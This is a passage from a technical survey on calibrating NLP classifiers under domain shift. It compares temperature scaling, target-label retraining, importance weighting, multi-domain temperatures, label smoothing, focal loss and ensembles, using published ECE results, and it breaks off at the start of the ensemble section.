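Suppose two companies run the same paraphrase classifier on the same tweets. One counts a pair as a paraphrase if the tweets have the same intent, and the other only if they have the same meaning. The classifier matches the first company's labels 90% of the time and the second's 70% of the time. Any method that computes confidence from the text alone gives both companies the same confidences. A mean confidence of 80% is 10 points too low for the first company and 10 points too high for the second, and any other mean is off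 by more than 10 points for at least one of them. ECE is at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so at least one company has an ECE of 10 points or more.

Collecting more unlabelled tweets would not help, because both companies have the same tweets. So no method can guarantee calibration on every target domain from source labels and target text alone, though it can still succeed on a particular domain. For example, using the temperature fitted on SNLI lowered RoBERTa's ECE on MNLI to 1.5 points without any MNLI labels, probably because little besides the text had changed. A method can also make an assumption about the labels, such as that a given text would get the same label in both domains, which may be reasonable but can't be confirmed from target text alone.

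### How many target labels a temperature needs

The most direct approach is to label a random sample of target texts and fit the temperature on those. Measuring mean confidence takes no labels, so most of the uncertainty is about accuracy. With $n$ labels and an accuracy of $a$, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

| Labelled target texts | Margin at 50% accuracy (points) | At 80% | At 90% |
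|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| 286 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| 625 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 2,500 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. A temperature fitted on log loss doesn't match mean confidence to accuracy exactly, but sampling error will affect it by a similar amount.

The number of labels needed depends on the size of the calibration error. RoBERTa seems to be overconfident by about 9.6 points on TwitterPPDB, and the margin of error in measured accuracy shrinks to that size with about 50 labels. On MNLI the gap is 3.6 points, and the margin shrinks to that size with about 500 labels. Detecting either gap reliably takes roughly twice as many. A correction with more parts needs even more data. If a developer splits 286 labels into ten equal bins and corrects each one separately, each bin has about 29 labels, and its measured accuracy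 has a margin of error of up to 18 points.

In *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models* (2022), Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues compared ways of using such labels when the new domain is another language. They fine-tuned XLM-R and multilingual BERT (mBERT) on English and tested them on XNLI, a set of translated inference pairs, and XCOPA, where the model picks the more plausible of two causes or effects. They had at most 2,500 labelled examples per language, and only 100 for XCOPA. The table gives the average ECE over languages other than English.

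| Dataset | Model | Uncorrected | English temperature | Target-language temperature | Further fine-tuning on target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | XLM-R | 13.34 | 6.74 | 5.41 | 7.67 |
| | mBERT | 12.34 | 6.29 | 4.77 | 3.14 |
| XCOPA | XLM-R | 20.07 | 15.95 | 16.02 | 8.94 |
| | mBERT | 23.51 | 20.02 | 20.09 | 3.75 |

On XNLI, the English temperature removes about half of the error, and target-language labels reduce it by only another 1.3 to 1.5 points. On XCOPA, the target-language temperature does no better than the English one, which is odd because an average error of 20 points should show up clearly in 100 labels. Further fine-tuning on the same 100 examples cuts ECE much more, but it also lowers accuracy, so the models may just have become less confident overall.

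Ahuja and colleagues recommend further fine-tuning unless the labelled sample is very small. In that case they prefer fitting a temperature, because a single number overfits less easily than a whole network. They advise combining either method with label smoothing.

### Recalibrating or retraining on the same labels

Temperature scaling can correct a classifier's confidence, but it doesn't change the predicted labels, so misclassified texts stay misclassified. In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) fine-tuned four encoders on 35,556 posts from a Kaggle dataset, labelled normal, depression, anxiety or stress, and tested them on Reddit comments and tweets. Accuracy was about 93% on Kaggle posts, 75% to 79% on Reddit and 41% to 47% on Twitter.

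They then set aside a tenth of each already labelled target dataset (625 comments and 286 tweets) to fit a temperature for each combination of encoder and platform. Average ECE across the eight combinations fell from 36.4 to 4.4 points on the remaining texts.

The Twitter figures look better than they are. RoBERTa's temperature was 9.52, which lowers a confidence of 99.99% to about 50% and one of 99% to about 38%, if the other three labels split the remaining probability equally. Nearly all its confidences therefore fall in a narrow range around its accuracy of 46%. Labelling every tweet "normal" with a constant confidence of 44% would give about the same accuracy and an ECE near zero.

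Pall and Yadav also used the same 625 or 286 texts to fine-tune each encoder for three more epochs. The table compares the two uses for BERT and RoBERTa only, because the other two encoders had already been trained on data related to the Reddit test set. AUC measures how well the probability of each label ranks posts with that label above posts without it, averaged over the four labels. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and applying a temperature barely changes the AUC.

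| Encoder | Platform | AUC before | AUC retrained | ECE with temperature | ECE retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Reddit | 0.642 | 0.819 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| | Twitter | 0.598 | 0.770 | 3.3 | 7.4 |
| RoBERTa | Reddit | 0.634 | 0.862 | 3.7 | 8.2 |
| | Twitter | 0.606 | 0.805 | 0.7 | 6.1 |

Retraining raised AUC by 0.216 on average over all eight combinations, but temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than retraining in seven of them. The retraining figures come from a single random seed, though an AUC gain this large is unlikely to be due to the choice of seed.

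Part of the gain probably comes from a change in what the labels mean. Pall and Yadav converted the Reddit and Twitter datasets' original emotion labels, changing sadness to "depression" and anger to "stress". Learning to recognize stress in Kaggle posts doesn't teach an encoder to label an angry tweet as "stress". A few hundred examples can teach it the new rule, but adjusting the temperature cannot. The improvement may be smaller where the labels keep their meaning.

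For most applications, retraining seems the better use of a few hundred labels, because good calibration adds little to a nearly useless classifier. A developer can also retrain on most of the labels and fit a temperature on the rest, though this widens the margin of error.

### When the target sample leaves out ordinary text

Target labels can also mislead if the sample differs from the text the classifier will receive. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) presents a Polish safety classifier that gives a separate probability for each of five categories of harmful content: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. The target data were 520 prompts from the Gadzi Język benchmark, most of them requests for help with something harmful.

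Corrections fitted on source data helped only slightly. An early version of the classifier had an average F1 score of 0.178 across the categories at a threshold of 0.5. Platt scaling, which multiplies the logit by one number and adds another, raised this to 0.218, and isotonic regression, which can fit any non-decreasing curve, raised it to 0.216. For the final version, Górski and colleagues fitted a threshold for each category on 172 of the target prompts, and F1 on the other 348 rose from 0.493 to 0.603. Also fitting a temperature for each category raised it to 0.699, with a 95% interval from 0.493 to 0.797.

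F1 measures decisions, so it is indirect evidence about calibration, and here the temperatures can't be the real cause of the gain. For a single category with logit $z$, temperature $T$ and threshold $t$,

$$\sigma(z/T) > t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad z > T\,\log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

where $\sigma$ turns a logit into a probability. Any decision rule with a temperature is therefore also available without one, at a different threshold. For crime, the fitted temperature was 4.3 and the threshold 0.025, which equals a threshold of about 0.00000014 on the original probabilities. The thresholds in the study are all multiples of 0.025, so the search without temperatures probably never tried one that low.

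Górski and colleagues also measured calibration directly, comparing each category's probability with how often the category applied. On the full benchmark, the temperatures improved the Brier score from 0.075 to 0.068 but raised ECE from 9.2 to 10.7 points. A temperature is a poor fit for this shift because it can move a category's probability towards or away from 0.5 but not across it. An earlier version of the classifier gave an average crime probability of 0.19 to the 505 prompts, out of 520, that had the crime label. No temperature could have raised that average above 0.5, whereas adding a constant to the logit could have.

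The benchmark also contains almost no safe text. With thresholds and temperatures fitted on it, the classifier flags every safe text as crime, which doesn't hurt the score on a test set where 97% of prompts have that label. When Górski and colleagues refitted them on a more balanced sample from the source data, the classifier flagged 5.5% of safe texts, but F1 on the benchmark dropped from 0.700 to 0.496. Neither sample represents real user messages, which would be mostly harmless but might include prompts like those in the benchmark.

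### Weighting source examples to resemble the target

Unlabelled target text is usually plentiful. Importance weighting uses it to decide which labelled source examples should count most when fitting the temperature. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, start from the average loss $\ell$ on the target domain, such as the log loss, and rewrite it as an average over the source:

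$$\mathbb{E}_{T}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{S}\!\left[\frac{\pi_T(x)\,\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_S(x)\,\pi_S(y\mid x)}\,\ell\right] = \mathbb{E}_{S}[w(x)\,\ell], \qquad w(x)=\frac{\pi_T(x)}{\pi_S(x)}$$

$S$ and $T$ stand for source and target. The second step assumes that a given text has the same label probabilities in both domains, so those terms cancel and leave the weight $w(x)$, which measures how much more common a text is in the target than in the source. The assumption fails for the two companies with different definitions of a paraphrase, and for the shift from Quora to TwitterPPDB.

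Nobody knows the probability of a text in either domain, so Pampari and Ermon estimate the ratio with a second classifier, a discriminator, that learns to tell source from target:

$$w(x) = \frac{n_S}{n_T}\cdot\frac{P(\text{target}\mid x)}{P(\text{source}\mid x)}$$

With equal numbers of source and target texts, a source example gets a weight of 4 if the discriminator assigns it an 80% probability of coming from the target, and 0.25 if that probability is 20%. This works only if the discriminator's probabilities are calibrated, so the method in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) fits a temperature to the discriminator too.

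Weighting becomes unreliable when the domains barely overlap. Suppose that 10 of 5,000 labelled photo captions resemble telephone conversations and each get a weight of 400, while the other 4,990 each get 0.2. The temperature is then fitted to the equivalent of about 16 examples, by the usual formula for effective sample size (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares).

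Pampari and Ermon reduce the problem by training the discriminator on internal features that differ less between the domains. But the assumption then has to hold for the features instead of the texts, and it could fail for texts with similar features, such as the sports and financial stories in the earlier example.

Their experiments, all on images, show that weighting depends heavily on how accurate the weights are. In one test, they changed the proportions of two kinds of picture from 1:4 to 4:1, so they knew the right weights. ECE was 13.4 points uncorrected, 12.4 with an ordinary source temperature, 3.0 with a weighted one and 2.7 with one fitted on target labels. They then estimated the weights for 12 shifts between artworks, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photos. Averaged over these shifts, ECE was 10.3 points uncorrected, 9.6 with an ordinary source temperature, 9.8 with a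 weighted one and 3.6 with one fitted on target labels. Weighting beat the ordinary source temperature on only six of the 12 shifts. On this evidence, weighting is hard to recommend for text, especially when a few hundred target labels can be obtained.

### Fitting on several source domains

Developers with labelled data from several domains can use the differences between them to prepare for a new one. The simplest way is to fit one temperature on all the domains together. *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) argues that a pooled set is more likely to overlap with the target, so fewer importance weights are extreme.

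A pooled temperature can still be wrong for every domain in the pool. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, fitted one on photos with many kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, treating each kind and severity as a domain. For one network, ECE on the pooled test photos was 1.1 points, but the average ECE within a domain was 5.8. Their own method predicts a temperature for each input:

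1. Fit a separate temperature $\hat{T}_k$ on held-out labelled examples from each source domain $k$.
2. Run those examples through the classifier, and save the vector $\Psi(x)$ that enters its last layer.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts $\hat{T}_k$ from $\Psi(x)$.
4. For a new input, compute the predicted temperature and divide the logits by it.

The user does not have to know which domain a new input belongs to. The table gives the average ECE on unseen domains for a ResNet-50.

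| Images | Uncorrected | One pooled temperature | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged photos | 6.87 | 5.70 | 4.55 |
| Cells under a microscope | 26.22 | 13.78 | 5.25 |
| Landmarks | 11.36 | 10.75 | 9.76 |

The gains are less dependable when the new domain is more extreme than any in the pool. Yu and colleagues also fitted temperatures on the four milder levels of damage and tested four networks on the worst level. The pooled temperature made calibration worse for three of them. In one of these, ECE was 6.4 points without correction, 10.5 with the pooled temperature and 8.3 with predicted temperatures.

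Their theory points to the same limit. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average distance between the confidence a correction gives and the confidence the best correction for that domain would give. Then

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} \le \sum_k \alpha_k\,\varepsilon_k + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda + \text{sampling error}$$

The weights $\alpha_k$ describe a mixture of the source domains, and $d$ is the distance between the mixture's inputs and those of the new domain. The remaining term, $\lambda$, is the lowest total error that a single correction could reach on the mixture and the new domain together. It is large when similar inputs need different confidences in the two. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labels from the new domain, as in the example of the two companies with the same tweets.

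Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, make the stronger claim that calibration across domains can show whether a classifier relies on unstable cues. Suppose a classifier gives a group of patients a 90% chance of being ill, and 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. The features behind that prediction evidently relate to illness differently in the two hospitals, so the relationship may differ again in a third. A classifier that is calibrated in both hospitals passes this check, and it is also calibrated on any mixture of their patients, because the share of ill patients at each predicted probability is the same in both.

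Wald and colleagues prove that passing the check is enough for a simple model. They assume that the features follow normal distributions and that the relation between $d$ of them and the label varies by domain. A linear classifier that is calibrated in more than $2d$ sufficiently different domains must then ignore those $d$ features, and it is calibrated in every other domain of the same type. With 50 unstable features, the guarantee would need more than 100 labelled domains, whereas MNLI has ten genres. Wald and colleagues treat the theorem more as motivation for their methods than as a justification. A constant classifier can also pass the check, so the check is useful only alongside a test of accuracy.

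Their main result on text comes from BERT classifiers that label online comments as toxic or not, with demographic groups as the domains. They compared three corrections: isotonic regression on the pooled data, a robust version that minimises the squared error in the worst group, and further training with a penalty for miscalibration in each group. All three can change accuracy, because they can move a comment's toxicity probability across 0.5. Average accuracy over the groups rose from 63.7% to 77.0% with the pooled correction, 79.0% with the robust one and 80.4% with the penalty.

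Most of that gain came from the pooled correction, which ignores the groups. Wald and colleagues also applied both methods to classifiers first trained with invariant risk minimisation, which already looks for predictors that work in every domain. On these, the pooled correction reached 69.0% and the penalty 68.5%. The test comments came from a different mix of the same groups, not from a new source, and the reported scores are accuracies, so the results do not show whether calibrating BERT across several kinds of text would lower its ECE on another kind.

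## Label smoothing and underconfidence

Label smoothing needs no labels from the new domain, because it changes only the fine-tuning targets. Desai and Durrett found that it cut RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG from 11.93 to 2.14, while a temperature fitted on SWAG left it at 11.22. But smoothing also multiplied RoBERTa's ECE on SWAG by five.

### The confidence that smoothing trains towards

Ordinary training gives the correct label a target of 1. With smoothing of strength $a$ and $K$ labels, the correct label gets $1-a$ and each of the others gets $a/(K-1)$. For the football pair, $a = 0.1$ gives targets of 0.9 for entailment and 0.05 for each of the other labels. If $q_k$ is the predicted probability of label $k$ and $y$ is the correct label, the loss is

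$$L = -(1-a)\log q_y - \frac{a}{K-1}\sum_{k \ne y}\log q_k$$

Unlike ordinary log loss, the smoothed loss has a minimum. With three labels, it occurs when the correct logit is 2.9 above the others. If the football pair's confidence rose to 0.98, further training would lower it.

Suppose that a label is right for a share $p$ of all texts like the one in question. Its target is $1-a$ for that share and $a/(K-1)$ for the rest, and the expected loss is lowest when the prediction equals the average target:

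$$q = p(1-a) + (1-p)\frac{a}{K-1}$$

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, give the same result for a variant that spreads $a$ over all $K$ labels, including the correct one. Subtracting $q$ from $p$ gives the underconfidence that smoothing builds in:

$$p - q = \frac{a(Kp-1)}{K-1}$$

With $a = 0.1$, this is 10 points for a label that is always right. The formula is linear in $p$, so substituting accuracy for $p$ gives the average over a test set. At BERT's and RoBERTa's accuracies on SNLI, Quora and SWAG, the average is between 7.3 and 8.7 points. Desai and Durrett, who used $a = 0.1$, measured ECEs of 6.1 to 10.0.

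The measured values on SNLI and Quora are about 2 points below the formula's predictions, roughly the amount that the usual overconfidence from fine-tuning would cancel. On SWAG they are 1 to 3 points above the predictions, which the formula doesn't explain. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but *Calibration Meets Explanation* (Li, Hu and Chen, 2022) reports that encoders trained with label smoothing were underconfident in some of their high-confidence predictions.

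Label smoothing earned its good reputation on models that were more overconfident than BERT and RoBERTa. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) found that it could calibrate image classifiers without temperature scaling. In *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (Lee and Cheon, 2020), an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier had an ECE of 12.1, so lowering its confidence by 8 or 9 points would improve its calibration. BERT and RoBERTa have an in-domain ECE of only about 2 before smoothing.

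Weaker smoothing should harm calibration less. Park and Caragea added smoothing to guided mixup, and RoBERTa's in-domain ECE stayed below 2.5 on all three source datasets. Their example of smoothing uses a strength of 0.001, and if they also trained with a value that small, the formula predicts only about 0.1 points of underconfidence.

### Smoothed encoders in and out of domain

The table gives Desai and Durrett's full comparison. "Scaled" means with a temperature fitted on the source domain.

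| Test set | Model | Ordinary | Ordinary, scaled | Smoothed | Smoothed, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (source) | BERT | 2.54 | 1.14 | 7.12 | 8.37 |
| | RoBERTa | 1.93 | 0.84 | 6.38 | 8.70 |
| Quora (source) | BERT | 2.71 | 0.97 | 6.33 | 8.16 |
| | RoBERTa | 2.33 | 0.88 | 6.11 | 8.69 |
| SWAG (source) | BERT | 2.49 | 0.85 | 10.01 | 10.89 |
| | RoBERTa | 1.76 | 0.76 | 8.81 | 11.40 |
| MNLI (target) | BERT | 7.03 | 3.61 | 3.74 | 4.05 |
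| | RoBERTa | 3.62 | 1.46 | 4.50 | 5.93 |
| TwitterPPDB (target) | BERT | 8.51 | 7.15 | 6.30 | 5.78 |
| | RoBERTa | 9.55 | 7.86 | 8.91 | 5.31 |
| HellaSWAG (target) | BERT | 12.62 | 12.83 | 5.73 | 5.34 |
| | RoBERTa | 11.93 | 11.22 | 2.14 | 2.23 |

Label smoothing worsens ECE in all six in-domain comparisons and improves it in five of the six out-of-domain ones. The exception is RoBERTa on MNLI, where the model was already fairly well calibrated without smoothing.

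Desai and Durrett conclude that label smoothing is generally more effective out-of-domain. That is true on average, but the average depends heavily on HellaSWAG. On MNLI, ordinary training with a source temperature beats smoothing for both models, though only slightly for BERT. On tweets, smoothing is better for BERT and the source temperature is better for RoBERTa.

The HellaSWAG result is also less reliable than it looks, because BERT's ECE after ordinary training was only 2.24 on the half of the dataset not used for testing. On the test half, smoothing seems to have lowered BERT's confidence by about 7 points or more. The same reduction on the other half would have left BERT underconfident by at least 4 points, and smoothing would have appeared to worsen calibration.

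### Why temperature scaling raised the error of smoothed models

Temperature scaling raised the ECE of the smoothed models in nine of the twelve rows, including all six in-domain ones. This is odd, because an underconfident classifier only needs a temperature below 1. Desai and Durrett searched temperatures from 0.01 to 5 in steps of 0.01. That range includes 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a search for the lowest ECE should not have raised ECE by 2 points on similar data.

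One possible explanation is that the temperature was fitted to the smoothed targets instead of the true labels. The best temperature would then move confidence towards the value in the formula and preserve the underconfidence.

| Source | Model | Underconfidence from the formula | ECE, smoothed | ECE, smoothed and scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | BERT | 8.5 | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| | RoBERTa | 8.7 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
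| Quora | BERT | 8.1 | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| | RoBERTa | 8.2 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| SWAG | BERT | 7.3 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| | RoBERTa | 7.7 | 8.8 | 11.4 |

On SNLI and Quora, scaling brings ECE to within half a point of the formula's value in all four cases. The match fails on SWAG, and Desai and Durrett's appendix describes the search as evaluating calibration error, which counts against this explanation. They don't list the smoothed models' temperatures, so the explanation remains a guess.

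Temperature scaling can still work on models trained with label smoothing. Li and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa with smoothing and an extra penalty, which applies when the words in a misclassified example influence the model more than those in a correctly classified one. In-domain ECE was between 6.5 and 8.8 before scaling, much like Desai and Durrett's results, and between 0.7 and 2.8 after. The same models trained without smoothing reached between 0.6 and 1.2 after scaling, so smoothing still brought no benefit in-domain.

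### Better recognition of new text, or lower confidence everywhere?

The low out-of-domain ECE has two possible explanations. Smoothing might make a classifier more sensitive to unfamiliar text, so that its confidence drops further when the domain changes. Or it might lower confidence everywhere, leaving the classifier underconfident in-domain until a shift lowers its accuracy to match its confidence, as with the earlier underconfident classifier whose calibration seemed to improve under shift.

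If label smoothing helps because it makes confidence more sensitive to domain shift, confidence should fall further between source and target than it does after ordinary training, and the advantage should remain after correcting the overall level of confidence. If it helps because it lowers confidence, the fall should be about the same or smaller; in the formula, a drop of 10 points in the true probability lowers a three-label classifier's confidence by only 8.5. In that case, smoothing should help most where ordinary training leaves the most overconfidence, and a temperature above 1 should have a similar effect.

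Desai and Durrett's figures allow a rough test. The table is based on three assumptions: smoothing left accuracy unchanged, the ordinary models were overconfident in every bin, and the smoothed models were underconfident in every bin on their source domain. It gives a range for the smoothed models because they could be overconfident or underconfident on the target domain.

| Shift | Model | Fall in confidence, ordinary (points) | Fall in confidence, smoothed (points) |
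|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI | BERT | 12.0 | 5.7 to 13.1 |
| | RoBERTa | 10.8 | 1.6 to 10.6 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG | BERT | 34.8 | 29.2 to 40.6 |
| | RoBERTa | 30.6 | 29.8 to 34.1 |

None of these ranges requires a larger fall than ordinary training produced. For RoBERTa, smoothing lowered confidence by about 11 points on SWAG and by 10 to 14 on HellaSWAG. Most of that reduction hurt calibration on SWAG but improved it on HellaSWAG.

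The formula doesn't explain the whole improvement. It would lower RoBERTa's average confidence on HellaSWAG only from 53.6% to 49.8%, which is still 8 points above its accuracy, but the measured ECE with smoothing was 2.14. Smoothing evidently lowered confidence on doubtful questions by more than its targets require, so some extra sensitivity is possible. The ranges for the tweets are too wide to support a conclusion.

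Dan and Roth found that smoothing can also change accuracy. They used $a = 0.1$ as well.

| Model | Accuracy change, MNLI (points) | ECE, MNLI | Accuracy change, TwitterPPDB (points) | ECE, TwitterPPDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | +8.8 | 19.6 → 3.7 | −0.4 | 8.9 → 5.1 |
| Mini | +5.3 | 15.6 → 6.2 | +1.7 | 10.0 → 5.3 |
| Small | +6.3 | 14.6 → 6.8 | +1.4 | 9.0 → 6.3 |
| Medium | +3.6 | 15.4 → 6.9 | +2.7 | 8.8 → 5.4 |
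| ALBERT | +1.5 | 8.4 → 4.2 | +1.1 | 8.1 → 6.8 |
| BERT-base | +1.5 | 7.3 → 5.0 | +2.9 | 7.6 → 7.1 |

These results are the best evidence in favour of smoothing. Only BERT-base on MNLI did clearly better with a source temperature, and smoothing did much better for the smaller models. The accuracy gains also reduce overconfidence directly. However, the tiny model's gain may be a copying error, because its reported accuracy with smoothing, 56.57%, is identical to the mini model's accuracy without it.

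The MNLI results can be explained without extra sensitivity. When the formula is applied to each ordinary model's implied confidence, the overall gap between the result and the smoothed model's accuracy is less than 6 points for all six models.

Xiao and colleagues found that BERT fine-tuned with label smoothing had a lower ECE out-of-domain than in-domain. Lower confidence on all text explains this better than sensitivity to new text does, because sensitivity alone would not make the classifier worse calibrated on familiar text.

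Label smoothing reduced sensitivity in more direct tests on image classifiers. Lee and Cheon trained networks on three image datasets and measured how well confidence separated images in those datasets from unrelated ones. Smoothing made the separation worse at every strength they tried. They compare smoothing to a method that trains a network to give all labels equal probability on unfamiliar images. Smoothing does a mild form of this on familiar images, which makes the two kinds harder to tell apart.

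Xia and colleagues tested a ResNet on a mixture of 40,000 photos and 50,889 sketches of the same kinds of object, and accepted the most confident 10% of its predictions. With ordinary training, these included 1,148 sketches, 6.4% of them misclassified. With a label smoothing strength of 0.1, they included 1,666 sketches, 17.8% of them misclassified, even though the smoothed network was more accurate overall.

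Their explanation starts from the gradient on the highest logit. Compared with ordinary training, smoothing adds a downward push of $a(p - 1/K)$, where $p$ is the true probability that the predicted label is right. The push is therefore stronger on predictions that are more likely to be right. Dividing each prediction's logits by their overall size largely restored the ranking.

Xia and colleagues ran one small test on text, training an older kind of network from scratch on film reviews. Smoothing again lowered the error rate but left more errors among the most confident predictions. It is unclear whether this holds for pretrained encoders under domain shift, but anyone who passes low-confidence texts to a reviewer should check how well confidence ranks correct predictions above errors before using smoothing.

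Smoothing more selectively may avoid the problem. Xie and colleagues predicted a separate temperature for each token in Llama 2. They got better calibration when they trained towards equal probabilities only where the model was wrong than when they smoothed every target.

Smoothing also tends to lose its advantage once the smoothed and unsmoothed models each have a suitable temperature. *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness* (2024) found that smoothing shrinks a network's features, which has nearly the same effect as dividing its logits by a temperature. In *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024), image classifiers trained without smoothing were calibrated at least as well as smoothed ones after temperature scaling. Minderer and colleagues saw the same bias towards lower confidence on distorted photos, and advise training without smoothing, then applying temperature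 scaling.

After temperature scaling, Li and colleagues' encoders also had a lower ECE without smoothing in all six out-of-domain comparisons. But scaling cut BERT's ECE on HellaSWAG from 11.64 to 2.11, which is hard to achieve with a temperature fitted on SWAG, so they may have used labels from the target domain. Without such labels, smoothing at 0.1 amounts to guessing that the model will be overconfident by 7 to 10 points, which was about right for HellaSWAG and too much for RoBERTa on MNLI.

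### Focal loss

Xiao and colleagues compared five losses for fine-tuning BERT and preferred focal loss to smoothing. Its inventors designed it for object detection, where easy examples greatly outnumber hard ones, and *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* proposed it for calibration. It multiplies the log loss by a factor that shrinks as the correct label's probability $q_y$ grows:

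$$\text{FL} = -(1-q_y)^{\gamma}\log q_y$$

With $\gamma = 0$, focal loss is ordinary log loss. With $\gamma = 3$, the log loss is multiplied by 0.125 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 50%, and by 0.001 when it gives 90%, so training mostly stops raising the model's confidence on examples it already gets right. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) gives a lower bound on focal loss that falls as predictions become more spread out, which helps explain why focal loss reduces overconfidence.

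Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule, and it can cause more underconfidence than label smoothing. If one of two labels is right 90% of the time, focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ is minimized at a confidence of about 65%, compared with 82% for smoothing at 0.1. If a label is always right, focal loss is minimized at 100% and the smoothed loss at 90%. Focal loss should therefore cause less underconfidence than smoothing when nearly all texts have an obvious label.

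In Xiao and colleagues' tests, focal loss had a competitively low ECE in-domain and out-of-domain on sentiment, inference and commonsense tasks. It also ranked first on how well low confidence identifies text from the other domain. That makes it a safer choice than smoothing when one model must serve both domains. However, they didn't compare it with ordinary training followed by temperature scaling, which they recommend separately.

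Later work tries to limit the underconfidence. *AdaFocal* (2022) found that a fixed $\gamma$ leaves some predictions underconfident while correcting others. Its method therefore adjusts $\gamma$ during training and can reverse the effect when confidence is too low. *Dual Focal Loss for Calibration* (2023) changes the loss for the same reason.

### Smoothing in instruction tuning

There is more overconfidence for label smoothing to remove in larger language models. Instruction tuning, which trains a pretrained model on requests paired with good answers, often makes these models overconfident. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found this overconfidence in every language it tested, even those unlikely to appear in the tuning data.

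Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned three models on each of three instruction datasets, with and without label smoothing of 0.1. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions, with five examples in each prompt. The table gives ECE on MMLU without and with smoothing.

| Tuning data | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B | Gemma2-2B |
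|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13.4 → 9.4 | 11.3 → 7.3 | 34.3 → 12.5 |
| Tulu3 | 9.6 → 2.8 | 5.0 → 1.2 | 34.1 → 2.0 |
| OpenHermes | 7.1 → 1.4 | 3.8 → 1.6 | 35.3 → 1.6 |

ECE also fell in every case on HellaSWAG and on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and accuracy changed by at most about a point. Mistral and Gemma have identical figures on HellaSWAG after tuning on Alpaca, which is probably a copying error. The results include no temperature-scaled baseline, so they don't show whether smoothing works better than temperature scaling, which takes less compute.

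The formula for encoders doesn't carry over directly, because these models choose the next token from a whole vocabulary. Gemma2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so each wrong token gets a target of only about 0.0000004. If the model answers with a letter and its confidence is calculated from the answer letters alone, the smoothed targets still allow almost complete certainty. The improvement must then come from something else, such as a limit on how far the logits can grow. Huang and colleagues suggest that smoothing preserves variety in the model's internal features, which fine-tuning tends to reduce.

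Huang and colleagues also found that smoothing helped the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter Llama3 models much less than the 8-billion-parameter version. They prove that a model with short internal vectors and a large vocabulary can't concentrate its probability as strongly, so smoothing has less overconfidence to correct. Gemma2-2B seems to be a counterexample, because it has short vectors and a very large vocabulary but showed the largest improvement on MMLU. They attribute this to the cap that Gemma2 places on its logits. This explanation is hard to follow, because a cap should make extreme confidence harder to reach.

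## Ensembles and approximate Bayesian fine-tuning

Temperature scaling and label smoothing lower confidence on familiar and unfamiliar text alike. An ensemble may be able to treat the two kinds of text differently. It averages the probabilities of several models trained for the same task, so its confidence depends on whether the models agree.

### How averaging changes confidence

Suppose three models classify two sentence pairs, and each assigns a probability of 0.90 to the label it predicts. All three predict the same label for the first pair, which resembles their training data, but one predicts a different label for the second.

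| Pair | Model | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| | average | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Unfamiliar | 1 and 2 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| | 3 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| | average | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

The ensemble's probability stays at 90% on the familiar pair and drops to 62% on the unfamiliar one. Temperature scaling could not lower model 1's probability on only the unfamiliar pair, because model 1 gives both pairs the same probabilities.

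The members have to choose different labels for this to work. If all three choose entailment, with confidences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, the ensemble's confidence is 0.83, exactly the average of theirs. For $M$ members,

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m(k) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\max_k p_m(k)$$

and the two sides are equal when every member has the same top label. If all three models have learned the same shortcut, they will make the same mistake on the unfamiliar pair, and the ensemble will make it with 90% confidence.

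Averaging can also make an ensemble underconfident. If each member is already calibrated on the source domain, averaging lowers confidence wherever members disagree, while accuracy usually stays the same or rises. Ensembles are therefore most useful when the members are overconfident and disagree much more on target text than on source text.

### Members that start from the same weights

Ovadia and colleagues' *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), which dealt mainly with images, set the expectation that ensembles hold up best under shift. Xiao and colleagues did not find this for fine-tuned encoders. For each encoder, they averaged five separately fine-tuned copies and compared the result with temperature scaling and two other methods. One, dropout sampling, kept switching off random parts of the network at test time, as dropout does during training, and averaged ten passes. The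 other learned a distribution over the weights of the classification layer and averaged 50 passes.

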